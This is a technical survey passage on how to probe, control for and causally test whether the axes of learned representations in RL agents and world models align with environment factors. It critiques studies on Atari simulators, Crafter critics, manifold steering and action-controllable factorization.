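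Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC, DCI and R² are all reliable if the factors are independent and there are as many axes as factors. They recommend R² for correlated factors. Value bottlenecks usually meet neither condition, but the recommended R² comes from a probe on the whole representation, so it doesn't distinguish a mixed code from an aligned one. The matrix of single-axis R² values does show mixing, though correlated factors inflate its off-diagonal entries.

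Derived quantities cause a further problem. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit where voltage is the product of current and resistance. An encoder that keeps current and resistance loses no information by dropping voltage, but none of the scores reliably reflects this when a factor depends jointly on two others. Adding the height of the free end to Acrobot's list of factors would cause the same problem.

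### Telling a rotation from a warp

A low diagonal score could come from rotation, warping or merging. We can separate them by giving the predictor more freedom in stages.

The first stage scores the axes as they are. The second rotates the representation to find the orientation with the best diagonal score. With k = 2, the researcher can try angles from 0° to 90° in small steps and recompute the matrix at each one. The third stage fits a linear probe to all the axes, which also allows stretching and shearing. The last stage fits a flexible probe. The researcher should choose the rotation and fit the probes on one set of states and report the scores on another.

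We can work out the results exactly for simple codes. The first two columns of this table use linear regressors, and every score is a mean over two factors. The swirl is the full-turn swirl on a disc from the previous section.

| Representation | Own axes | Best rotation | Linear probe, both axes | Flexible probe, both axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, (a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 30° | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
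| Sheared, (a, a + b) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Swirled disc | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Merged, (a, a) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rotated and sheared codes have the same score on their own axes, but only the rotated one reaches 1 after the search. Rotation doesn't help with the swirl, where only a nonlinear probe can recover the factors. No probe can recover b from the merged code. An axis that holds a³ would score slightly below 1 in the first column, but replacing the linear regressors with flexible ones would raise its score to 1.

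Eastwood and colleagues define a score, explicitness, that compares simple probes with flexible ones. They train probes of increasing capacity, plot test error against capacity, and measure the area between this curve and the lowest error reached. If the simplest probe does as well as any other, the area is zero and explicitness is 1. If the simplest probe is linear and informativeness and explicitness both equal 1, the factors are identified up to an invertible linear map. Under further conditions on how importance is measured, if disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, each axis is an invertible function of one factor.

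They also trained image autoencoders of different sizes on a dataset with seven factors. Informativeness was 0.75 with five latent numbers, 0.92 with seven and 0.99 with ten. Explicitness stayed between 0.71 and 0.74 for these sizes and reached 0.93 with 500 latent numbers. Larger representations are therefore easier to decode with simple probes, so a high linear R² from a wide layer doesn't imply that a two-number bottleneck would do as well.

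Scores from linear and flexible probes can also move in opposite directions. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) adds a training target to models that predict future representations. In the Two-Room environment, the target made linear probes less accurate and flexible probes more accurate. The paper interprets this as a better but more entangled encoding of position. A researcher who ran only the linear probe would have concluded that the encoder had lost information.

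### Controls

A score means little without an untrained baseline, the simplest of which is an encoder with the same architecture and random weights. Random encoders can score well, especially when the observation already lists the factors. For example, if an encoder linearly maps four independent factors to two linearly independent axes, the R² of a linear probe on both axes, averaged over the four factors, is exactly 2/4 = 0.5, whatever the weights are. The same average from a trained encoder is therefore not evidence that it learned anything about the factors, although training may have improved the selection of factors it keeps.

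A probe on the raw observation gives a second baseline, which shows whether the encoder made a factor easier to decode or only preserved it.

Training a probe on shuffled labels tests the probe itself. Its held-out R² should be about 0 or below, and a clearly positive score means that information is leaking from the training states to the test states. The most likely cause is that neighbouring frames of one episode land on both sides of the split, so a flexible probe can recognise a test frame's neighbours and copy their labels. Shuffling individual labels hides this leak because neighbouring frames no longer have similar labels. Exchanging the label sequences of whole episodes keeps those labels similar, so the test can detect the leak.

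The remedy is to split by episode. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) does this for robot tasks and repeats the fit over five random splits. *PhyLatent* (2026) also keeps episodes separate, and it varies the amount of data used to train the probe. On the Cube task, going from 1% of that data to all of it raised R² from 0.27 to 0.74 for a baseline model and from 0.61 to 0.87 for the paper's own model. Two probing studies that use different numbers of labelled states may therefore report different scores for the same encoder.

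For value networks, the most important control is to predict the factor from value alone. If a factor has a correlation of 0.8 with value, an axis that contains only value has an R² of 0.64 for that factor and could easily be mistaken for a meaningful axis. Comparing a probe trained on V with one trained on both V and the axis shows how much the axis adds. If R² rises from 0.64 to 0.70, the axis explains only a sixth of what value leaves unexplained. For a DQN agent, the baseline should include all the Q-values, because the head has to compute them anyway. In the corridor example, where position and value determine each other, the gain in R² would always be 0, which is correct because no score can determine whether the axis should be labeled position or value.

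Another control leaves whole combinations of factors out of training. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that had learned two sets of rules for responding to the same four images. The rules switched without warning, so the current set was a hidden variable, which they called the context. They trained a linear decoder to recognise the context using only rewarded trial types, then tested it on unrewarded ones. They called its accuracy on this test cross-condition generalisation performance.

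This is stricter than an ordinary test on held-out trials. If every trial type produces its own arbitrary pattern of activity, a linear decoder with enough neurons can learn which patterns belong to which context and classify new trials of the same types. But it can classify a type it never trained on only if the context changes the activity in a similar way across trial types. In DoorKey, the equivalent would be to train a probe to detect whether the door is open, using states where the agent faces up or down, then test it on states where the agent faces left or right.

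Bernardi and colleagues point out that rotating the activity doesn't change this score for a linear decoder, so the score in its usual form doesn't test axes. It does test them if the probe receives only one axis. In the 30° example, suppose we train a probe to predict a from h₁ using only states with b = −1. Since b is constant, h₁ determines a and the probe's R² is 1. On states with b = 1, every prediction is too high by 1/cos 30°, or about 1.15, and R² falls to −0.33. A ridge probe (a linear probe with a small penalty on its weights) that receives both axes keeps an R² close to 1, because it learns the direction of a, along which b has no effect.

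The last control is to repeat the analysis across training runs. The symmetry argument in the previous section implies that an agent with a fixed random bottleneck should learn a different orientation each time. For two perfectly represented factors, the diagonal score would vary between 0.5 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected mean over ten runs would be 0.82, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a mean of 0.95 would be good evidence of alignment, though a single run at 0.95 would not. The ten seeds that Todorov and Sabatelli already trained for each configuration would be enough for this comparison.

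One can also compare runs without labels by predicting one run's axes from another's on the same states. If the runs differ only by a rotation, a rotation search will bring the score to 1. This would show that training determines the shape of the manifold, but it wouldn't show what the axes represent.

### Probes of learned simulators

Most recent probing of this kind has studied world models, networks that learn to simulate an environment and inside which many agents train or plan. World models learn to predict frames, or representations of frames, rather than value. A world model needs a ball's position to draw the ball, even if the position doesn't affect reward. A value network can discard anything that doesn't change its predictions, so a high score for a world model doesn't imply a high score for a value manifold.

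Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, compared two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the tokens of later frames. DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise, using a network that narrows to a bottleneck in the middle and widens again. Zhang took the true positions and scores from the game's memory and collected 10,000 frames per game. For each layer and each factor, Zhang trained a linear probe and a small neural network, with five-fold cross-validation. The best layers in Breakout had these R² values:

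| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, flexible probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, flexible probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are uninformative, because raw pixels do just as well. Only the ball results test the simulators. Zhang takes the raw pixels' negative scores there as evidence that the simulators extract structure that is hard to read from the image. This is probably right, but the comparison overstates the simulators' advantage. A probe that always predicted the mean would score about 0, so −1.31 means the pixel probe overfitted. With at least 4,096 pixels per frame and about 8,000 training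 frames, stronger regularisation might have changed the result considerably.

The transformer in IRIS also added little. The part that compresses single frames already had an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the best transformer layer reached 0.85. Most of the decodable structure was therefore present before the model predicted the future. In Pong, where the scene is simpler, linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

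Zhang concludes that both simulators represent the game approximately linearly. This is true of the best layers but not of every layer. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout had an R² of −0.27, while a flexible probe reached 0.91, so the layer encoded the position nonlinearly. Probes alone can't show whether a model uses the directions they find, so Zhang also tested this in IRIS by shifting its activity along those directions.

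Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, tested whether better latent geometry makes a simulator more accurate. They used two mazes and a Minecraft map, all with fixed layouts and first-person views. Their baseline was a variational autoencoder with a separate model of the dynamics. To the autoencoder they added one loss that pulls together frames from the same short stretch of a trajectory and another that spreads out frames from different trajectories. They then froze the encoder and trained a small neural network to predict the agent's position and orientation. The mean squared error on held-out data fell in all three worlds:

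| World | Baseline | With the added losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 maze | 0.082 | 0.031 |
| 9 × 9 maze | 0.106 | 0.058 |
| Minecraft map | 0.137 | 0.081 |

They also divided the representations into 20 clusters and coloured each frame's true position on the map by its cluster. The baseline's clusters were scattered across distant places, often because walls of the same colour looked alike. With the added losses, each cluster covered mostly one region, and simulated trajectories stayed accurate for longer.

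In this case, encouraging smoothness in time improved the decoding of nameable variables, probably because frames close in time are also close in physical space, while similar-looking frames may not be. But both added losses depend only on distances between embeddings, so they don't favor axes that line up with the map's coordinates. Xia and colleagues describe the new representations as more "linearly predictive" of the agent's state, but they used a nonlinear probe, which can't show that the relationship is linear. The probe's errors are also hard to compare with R² values because the paper doesn't give the variance of the combined position and orientation targets.

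Several 2026 studies probe models that predict representations of future frames instead of the frames themselves. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), linear probes on the full representation reach a held-out R² of 0.995 or more for the cosine of a joint angle in every model tested. In another task, the R² for one of those models, DINO-WM, is only 0.42 for the sine of twice an angle. Averaging the scores over factors would hide this difference.

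High decodability doesn't guarantee good planning either. *PhyLatent* finds that the two are related but not identical, and treats its own probe scores cautiously because the model was trained with related physical quantities as targets.

These studies all fit their probes to a whole layer or embedding, so even a linear R² of 0.999 for a joint angle does not show whether any single unit encodes that angle.

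## Changing the state or the representation and watching the result

A probe can read a factor perfectly from a representation even if the network doesn't use that factor. To find out whether the output depends on the factor, researchers have to intervene. They can change one factor of the environment and measure how the representation or the predicted value changes, or they can change the representation and measure how the output changes.

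### Editing the game

Naderi and colleagues changed the environment of a PPO agent that plays Crafter. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement, plus 0.1 when its health rises and minus 0.1 when its health falls. It observes the game as a list of symbols, so the researchers could replace one tile or inventory entry without changing anything else. They froze the agent after 10 billion training steps and collected the states to edit from 10,000 episodes of its play.

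Their algorithm checks whether the critic, the network that estimates value, ranks edited states as the rules of the game imply. For each selected state, they generate edited versions s₁, …, s_m and use their knowledge of the game to write down an expected ordering, such as V(s₁) < V(s₂) < … < V(s_m). The state counts as a success only if the critic's values satisfy every inequality in that ordering, and the success rate is the share of selected states that succeed.

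For example, an agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took the state just before the first diamond in each successful episode and made four versions of it by keeping the pickaxe or deleting it from the inventory, and keeping the visible diamonds or turning them into stone. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe. The version with both the diamonds and the pickaxe should have the highest value. The last column of the table gives the success rate of a critic that orders the versions at random.

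| Edit | Required ordering | States | Success rate | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Both present has the highest value of four | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Both present has the highest value of four | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | Ripe above unripe | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Inventories from early and late in an episode, swapped | Late inventory has the lower value in both observations | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |

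They also tested whether water matters more to a thirsty agent. For each state, they set health to 2 or 9 and the internal water level to 0 or 9, and calculated how much the visible water tiles added to the value. In 82.25% of states, the tiles added most when both levels were low. The same test with cows and food gave 83.24%. Most of the failures in the water test involved health. With health at 2, the tiles added more when internal water was 0 than when it was 9 in 98.47% of states. With internal water at 0, they added more when health was 2 than when it was 9 in only 85.63% of states.

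The diamond ordering is weaker evidence than its success rate suggests. A critic that added separate bonuses for a diamond and a pickaxe would also give the highest value to the state with both, without any rule connecting the two items. A more direct test would compare how much value a diamond adds when the pickaxe is present and when it is absent, as the water test does for thirst. The swapped inventories are evidence against separate bonuses, because they suggest that extra items usually lower the value, but that experiment changed all 12 inventory entries at once.

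The effect of the inventory can also hide the rule that collecting stone requires a wood pickaxe. The critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory outweighing everything else when a resource is common.

They interpret the inventory result as a sign that the critic has learned the game's rewards are finite. The agent has no memory, so a full inventory is its best evidence that it has already collected most of them. But the edit also shows that the critic relies on a correlation between having a full inventory and having few rewards left. An agent given a full set of tools at the start of an episode would still have every achievement open to it. It might fail to collect some of them, since its policy also depends on the inventory. Running the game from the edited states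 and adding up the rewards would show how wrong the critic is.

All these results come from a single training run. All but the inventory swaps also come from states shortly before the agent collected something, so they provide little evidence about how the critic values a distant diamond.

### The right values without a matching axis

The Crafter tests only compare values, and V(s) = H(h(s)) stays the same under any change of coordinates that the head undoes. An encoder with aligned axes, a rotated copy and a swirled copy would therefore all have exactly the same success rates.

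A critic can even pass the diamond test without representing the diamond as a separate factor. Let D be 1 if a diamond is visible and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 if the agent has an iron pickaxe and 0 otherwise. Suppose the encoder outputs one number, h = D × P, and the head returns it as the value. The state with both has value 1 and the other three have value 0, so the success rate is 100%. But those three states are all encoded as h = 0. If all four combinations are equally common, no probe can predict D or P from h with an R² above 1/3.

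If we add a second number that is independent of the first and has the same variance, such as a measure of health, and rotate the two axes by 45°, a linear probe for D on either axis has an R² of only 1/6. After the rotation, neither axis represents D × P alone, even if we name it "a collectable diamond" and add it to the list of factors.

Testing the axes with edited states requires recording h. We change one factor at a time, holding the others fixed, and measure how much h changes along each axis. If the axes are aligned with the factors, each factor changes h along only one axis. In the Mountain Car example with axes p + v and p − v, raising p by 0.1 changes both coordinates by 0.1, which exposes the mixing. Correlations between factors in the agent's behaviour inflate a matrix of R² values but don't affect this measurement. Naderi and colleagues examined only the critic's output, so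 their experiments don't show whether the axes are aligned with the factors.

### Shifting along a probe's direction

To change the representation, the simplest method is to take the direction that a linear probe uses to read a factor and shift the representation along it:

h′ = h + α · ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the shift. Zhang applied this shift in the sixth of IRIS's ten transformer layers, for the ball's horizontal position, the ball's vertical position and the paddle's position in Breakout. Zhang then measured the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's predictions before and after the shift. The divergence rose with the size of the shift, with a correlation of 0.97 for each of the three positions. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

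The correlation is much less informative than it looks. For small shifts in any direction that affects the output, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. If the shifts are evenly spaced from zero upwards, their sizes and their squares have a correlation of about 0.97. A random direction could therefore give the same correlation, and the experiment didn't test any random directions for comparison. The difference between factors is better evidence. At α = 40, the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball's (0.033 against 0.002), so the model is at least more sensitive to one direction than to the others. But KL divergence measures only how much the predictions changed, so it can't show whether the ball or paddle moved to the right place.

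A shift that has no effect is hard to interpret too. Suppose a representation holds a quantity q mixed with an unrelated quantity n,

h₁ = q + n,  h₂ = n,

and the output is h₁ + h₂. A linear probe reads q perfectly as h₁ − h₂, so its direction is (1, −1). Shifting along this direction raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged. Yet the output does depend on q. When q itself changes, the representation moves along (1, 0), and the output changes with it. The direction for reading a factor is therefore not always the direction in which the factor moves the representation.

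In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of direction in agents built on three open language models. The agents had two tasks: finding a path through a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles, and buying a product on a simulated shopping site. Linear probes predicted which of the available actions was best. On the grid, only the probe was right in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, and only the agent was right in at most 1.8%. On the shopping task, only the probe was right in 39.8% to 43.9% of states, and only the agent in 8.3% to 12.7%. They call this gap value-policy dissociation.

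Shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the agents' choices. The proposed alternative derives the shifts from edited states. On the grid, it uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one cell is blocked or free. A linear map is fitted from the resulting changes in decoded value to the changes in the hidden state, then used to construct the shifts. In later layers, these shifts moved the agents towards the better action more consistently. Neither random shifts of the same size nor a control that scrambled the fitted relationship reproduced the pattern. Applying the shifts during play raised the smallest model's success rate on 100 test mazes from 14% to 30%, and the largest model's average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

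These controls make the evidence for use much stronger than in the IRIS experiment. It is less certain that the agents had computed the values they did not use. Luo and colleagues trained the probes on correct values, so a probe might combine information that the model stores for other purposes. On the grid, though, the probes also ranked actions correctly when an obstacle required a detour, which is harder to explain if they were simply reading the distance to the goal.

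A DQN agent's choices follow directly from its values, because it always takes the action with the highest Q. A PPO agent has separate heads for policy and value, so a shift of h could change V without changing any action probability. Any test of what a PPO agent's axes do should therefore record both V and the action probabilities.

Another problem with large networks is that information can reach the output by several routes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), replacing a single layer's activity with activity from a state with a different agent or goal position never changed the chosen action in 456 runs, while replacing the activity in all layers always did. The bottleneck in Todorov and Sabatelli's agents is easier to test because the head receives only h.

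### Edits that leave the manifold

An edit can also create a state the agent would never reach. Pickaxes don't wear out in Crafter, so an agent that has made one keeps it for the rest of the episode. Putting an early inventory into a late observation can place the agent deep in a cave without the tools it needed to get there. The critic still outputs a value, but it was never trained on such a state.

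The same happens inside the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider representations that fill a disc of radius r. If we take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which lies outside the disc, √2r from the centre. They prove that exchanging coordinates will eventually produce points outside the shape for every shape except a box whose sides run along the axes.

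The thin shapes in the Acrobot and Freeway plots are an extreme case. If h₂ is a one-to-one function of h₁ along a curve, swapping a coordinate between two different points on the curve always produces points off it. Changing h₁ while holding h₂ fixed, which is the obvious way to test an axis, therefore tests the head almost entirely on inputs that never occurred in training.

Grant and colleagues use a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B to show how this kind of test can go wrong. They take the difference between the average A and the average B representation and add it to representations from class B. The network then classifies them as A. For one of the two B inputs, this result comes entirely from a ReLU unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. The edit appears to confirm that the network uses this difference to tell the classes apart, even though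 the unit responsible plays no part in its normal operation.

Some departures are harmless, for example when the next layer's weights cancel the change. But it is hard to be sure that a departure is harmless, because an edit with no visible effect in one context can change the output in another. Grant and colleagues suggest an extra loss that keeps edited representations close to natural ones with the same factor values. On an artificial task, this loss reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They note that smaller departures lower the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't remove it.

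### Steering along a curve

A more direct solution is to move along the manifold itself. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compare two ways of moving between representations h₀ and h₁. Linear steering follows the straight line between them:

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁, for t from 0 to 1

Manifold steering first fits a smooth function s that turns a coordinate u into a point on the manifold. If u₀ and u₁ are the coordinates of the two ends, the path is

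π(t) = s( (1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁ )

The coordinate changes at a steady rate while the representation follows the curve.

In the paper's first examples, the language model Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average representations of the seven answers form a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from any day. Linear steering made the model's answer jump between days that aren't adjacent, which the paper calls "teleportation". Manifold steering moved the answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Across four such tasks, manifold steering's outputs were on average 2.8 times closer to the unedited model's outputs than linear steering's were.

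The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because manifold steering changed only 64 principal components of the model's activity and kept the rest from the prompt, while linear steering replaced all of it. Some of the damage from linear steering may therefore come from what it erased rather than from the straight path. But *PersonaManifold* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language model personas. Straight paths between some personas cross regions with no observed data and produce incoherent behaviour, while straight and curved paths nearly coincide where the manifold is flat.

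For a two-dimensional surface, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the cells of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word neighbours the one before on the grid. The model's representations of the 25 words came to lie on a curved sheet resembling the grid. The researchers averaged the representations for each cell and fitted a smooth surface s(row, column) through the averages. Changing the row coordinate moved the model's predictions up or down the grid while keeping them in nearly the same column, and changing the column coordinate moved them left or right in nearly the same row. Linear steering again produced jumps.

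They also trained a world model of Mountain Car. It turns each image into 64 numbers, combines them with the action and its memory of earlier steps, and predicts the next image. They collected representations from 100 episodes, averaged them within narrow bins of the car's position, and fitted a curve through the averages. Steering along this curve from position −0.4 to 0.4 produced images of a car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line instead, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination.

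### Geometry in place of axes

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the right units for analysing a network are "intrinsic coordinates on manifolds in activation space", meaning positions along a curve or surface rather than raw axes. The case for this is strong, because if the head can absorb any rotation, the direction of an axis is an accident of training and is unrelated to what the agent does. On the word grid, the surface's coordinates give separate control of two nameable factors, which is what people usually want from aligned axes. On this view, Todorov and Sabatelli should have looked for meaning along the curve rather than in the axes, and a thin curve can be interpretable even if neither of its axes is.

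Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the connection in reverse. They chose a natural sequence of outputs, such as the days of the week in order, and searched for representations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search bent the line towards the curve they had fitted separately. For weekdays, the path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the path and 0.24 for the line.

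Even an axis that represents a factor perfectly may be a poor handle for changing it. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix,

φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t)

The first coordinate is exactly t, so it identifies the factor. But if we start at t = 0 and raise the first coordinate to π, leaving the others fixed, we arrive at (π, 1, 0). The true representation of t = π is (π, −1, 0), two units away.

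These results are persuasive evidence against editing along straight lines or single axes, but they don't establish that the meaning comes from the geometry, because the researchers supplied much of that meaning themselves. They used the known order of the letters and ages as coordinates, the true rows and columns for the word grid, and the simulator's positions for Mountain Car. For weekdays and months, they read the coordinate from the angle around the loop, but only after averaging the representations by correct answer. They acknowledge that they relied on known relationships and that a method without labels would apply more widely.

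The choice of coordinates on a surface matters as much as the choice of axes did. We could describe the same sheet by a = row + column and b = row − column. Changing a while holding b fixed would move the predictions diagonally across the grid, just as smoothly. The sheet's edges can't determine which coordinates are right, even though they might suggest rows and columns, because the map that swirls the inside of a square leaves the edges unchanged.

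A curve has less freedom, since its coordinate can only be stretched, compressed or reversed, but someone still has to work out what that coordinate represents. Position along the thin Acrobot curve, for instance, might represent value, the height of the free end or the time since the start of the episode.

The labels also help explain the orderly transitions. The fitted surface passes exactly through the average representation of every cell, so a path along it down one column reaches each intermediate cell's average in turn. A straight line between the column's ends may not come near those averages. A useful third comparison would join the same averages with short straight segments. If that path worked as well as the one along the surface, the order of the averages would matter more than the curvature between them.

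Whether the model uses the grid-shaped geometry at all is also disputed. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation, tested on a 4 × 4 grid with the same language model. Some attention heads find which word followed the current one earlier in the text, and repeating that word is always a valid answer because every step of the walk goes to a neighbour. Disabling the 32 strongest of these heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible in the plot.

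Other heads copy information from the previous word, which is always a neighbour, into the current one. To test this copying alone, the ICLR Blogposts article gave each cell a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this mixing produced a clear grid under PCA. Mixing strengthens patterns that change slowly across the grid and cancels a checkerboard pattern completely, so the largest components match the layout. The article doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, although these heads are active from the start.

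*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use such a grid for a new task. After the random walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as moving two cells down, and asked the model to apply it to a new case. Open models reached about 40% accuracy on a 4 × 4 grid for rules of one or two steps. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely "inert", meaning that a probe can decode them but they play no causal role in the response.

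Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) report evidence on the other side in *Belief or Circuitry?*. They mixed walks from two graphs and found that both layouts were present in separate directions. Replacing activity in late layers almost fully transferred the preference for one graph to another prompt. Shifting along a straight direction also moved predictions as intended, while controls with shifts of the same size or shuffled labels failed. They suggest that models both copy earlier steps and infer the structure. If so, the geometry has some causal role, but a neat grid on a plot is a poor guide to how large that role is.

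The Mountain Car result depends even more on labels, because the fitted curve closes on itself. The left wall and the goal are at opposite ends of the track, but their representations are neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to both places looking distinctive in the images. Straight-line distance between representations is therefore almost useless for measuring how far apart two positions are. One can recover the track only by following the curve in the order of the true positions.

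The reported correlation of 0.996 between distances along this curve and distances along a curve of "behaviour" is partly a result of the method, because both sets of distances come from the same representations. The behaviour probabilities for each position were calculated from how close a representation was to that position's point on the fitted curve, not from the predicted images. The smooth images are independent evidence, and more convincing.

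The researchers also chose position as the coordinate. Mountain Car's state includes velocity, which a linear probe recovered from the encoder with an R² of about 0.90. If they had binned the representations by velocity instead, they would presumably have obtained a different curve and named its coordinate differently.

Finally, this network predicts images, so like the Atari simulators it has to keep differences between states that a value network could discard. A value network would still need to distinguish the wall from the goal, because a car at rest against the wall is dozens of steps from finishing. But it could merge two states on opposite sides of the valley if they have the same number of steps left.

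## Training on the effects of actions

A researcher who edits one factor of a state can record which coordinates of the representation change. An agent also changes the state whenever it acts, and some of its actions change only one factor. Suppose an agent on an open floor can step right, which adds 1 to its position x, or up, which adds 1 to y. If the axes of its representation are x and y, a step right moves the representation by (1, 0). If the axes are rotated by 45°, the same step moves it by about (0.71, 0.71). A value loss is the same in both cases, but a loss that penalises actions for changing many coordinates would be lower in the first.

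### Independently controllable factors

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues illustrate the idea with a desk lamp that has two switches, one for the power and one for changing the light between warm and cold. The lamp occasionally changes on its own. Suppose the power flips with probability 0.01 when nothing is pressed, and pressing its switch raises this to 0.9. A flip is 90 times as likely after a press as after doing nothing. This ratio is the same whether or not the colour also changed, because the power switch has no effect on the colour. Comparing a press with doing nothing therefore isolates the power, and the same comparison for the other switch isolates the colour. Neither comparison can isolate the lamp's weight or shape, because the switches don't affect them.

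The idea dates back to *Independently Controllable Features* (2017) and *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), which define a factor as independently controllable if some policy changes it without changing the others. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) turned this definition into a training objective that needs no reward from the environment. One network generates a change φ in the representation, and a policy is trained to produce it. The score is high when the actual change, h′ − h, matches φ better than it matches other generated changes.

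They tested this in a small maze with a two-number bottleneck. The method found four directions of change, one for each direction of movement, although they had added a duplicate "up" action and a diagonal one. When plotted, the agent's positions formed a grid with x and y at right angles.

Right angles don't guarantee that the axes line up with x and y. The score in this experiment depends only on the distance between h′ − h and φ, so rotating the representation and the proposals together doesn't change it. In one version of the method, the proposals are the corners of a square. If "right" is (1, 1) and "up" is (−1, 1), each axis mixes x and y equally. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues say the earlier work had limited success in aligning its grid with the true positions.

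A simpler variant trains a separate policy for each axis, which removes the freedom to rotate the axes. Thomas and colleagues tried it on a grid with two movable digits and eight actions. For each of the four position coordinates, at least one axis varied almost linearly with it. But they report that their learning algorithm was unstable and that the proposals often collapsed to a few of the possible changes.

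### A ratio that removes the camera

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues developed Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), which learns from recorded transitions instead of training policies for each change. ACF requires a no-op action a₀, which lets the environment evolve without interference. They assume that an action changes the behaviour of some factors and that every other factor evolves as it would under a₀.

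The agent receives an image x = o(s), where o is an unknown smooth, invertible function. Converting a probability density over states into one over images introduces a factor J(x′), which depends on how much o stretches or compresses small volumes near the next image x′. This factor is unknown, but it is the same for every action. If action a affects only factor j, dividing by the density under the no-op gives

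T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀) = Tⱼ(s′ⱼ | s, a) / Tⱼ(s′ⱼ | s, a₀)

J(x′) and the terms for all the unaffected factors cancel. The left-hand side involves only images, which the agent has, and the right-hand side varies with only one factor of the next state.

To see how this can rule out a rotation, suppose x and y each change by independent normal noise with variance 1, and stepping right adds 1 to the average change in x. Writing Δx for the actual change, the logarithm of the ratio is

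log r(right) = Δx − ½

For a step up, the ratio is Δy − ½. If we rotate the axes by 45°, so that u = (x + y)/√2 and w = (x − y)/√2, the noise in u and w is still independent and normal, so a model that uses these axes predicts the next state just as well. But the ratio for a step right becomes (Δu + Δw)/√2 − ½, which depends on both axes, as does the ratio for a step up. We can therefore distinguish the two encoders by counting the axes each ratio depends on, but not by comparing their predictive accuracy.

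### Three losses and a theorem

ACF gives each axis its own small network, called an energy, and models the transition as

T(z′ | z, a) ∝ exp( E₁(z′₁, a, z) + … + E_K(z′_K, a, z) )

Each energy receives the whole current representation z but only one coordinate of the next one. Subtracting the no-op's energies from the action's gives the log ratio, up to a constant. The encoder and the energies train together on three losses:

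- The forward loss requires the model to pick the true next state out of a batch of candidates.
- The inverse loss requires it to infer the action from the states before and after.
- The ratio loss trains a classifier for each action, which uses the energy differences to tell that action's transitions from others.

Another small network estimates how often the agent chose each action when collecting the data, so that common actions don't distort the ratios. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues point out that the forward and inverse losses alone don't rule out a rotation.

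The theorem guarantees that each axis is an invertible function of one factor, under several conditions. The image must determine the state, and the encoder must be smooth and invertible, so it cannot merge different states. The possible states must form a connected region. Each factor needs an action that affects it alone and makes its next value behave differently than it would under the no-op. The energies must match the true transition probabilities. Finally, the sparsity condition requires that, for each action, the difference between its energies and the no-op's vary along at most one axis.

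The proof uses the chain rule. Let h now be the map from true factors to learned axes, and J_h its matrix of partial derivatives. For each action,

(gradient of the log ratio in the factors) = J_hᵀ · (gradient of the log ratio in the axes)

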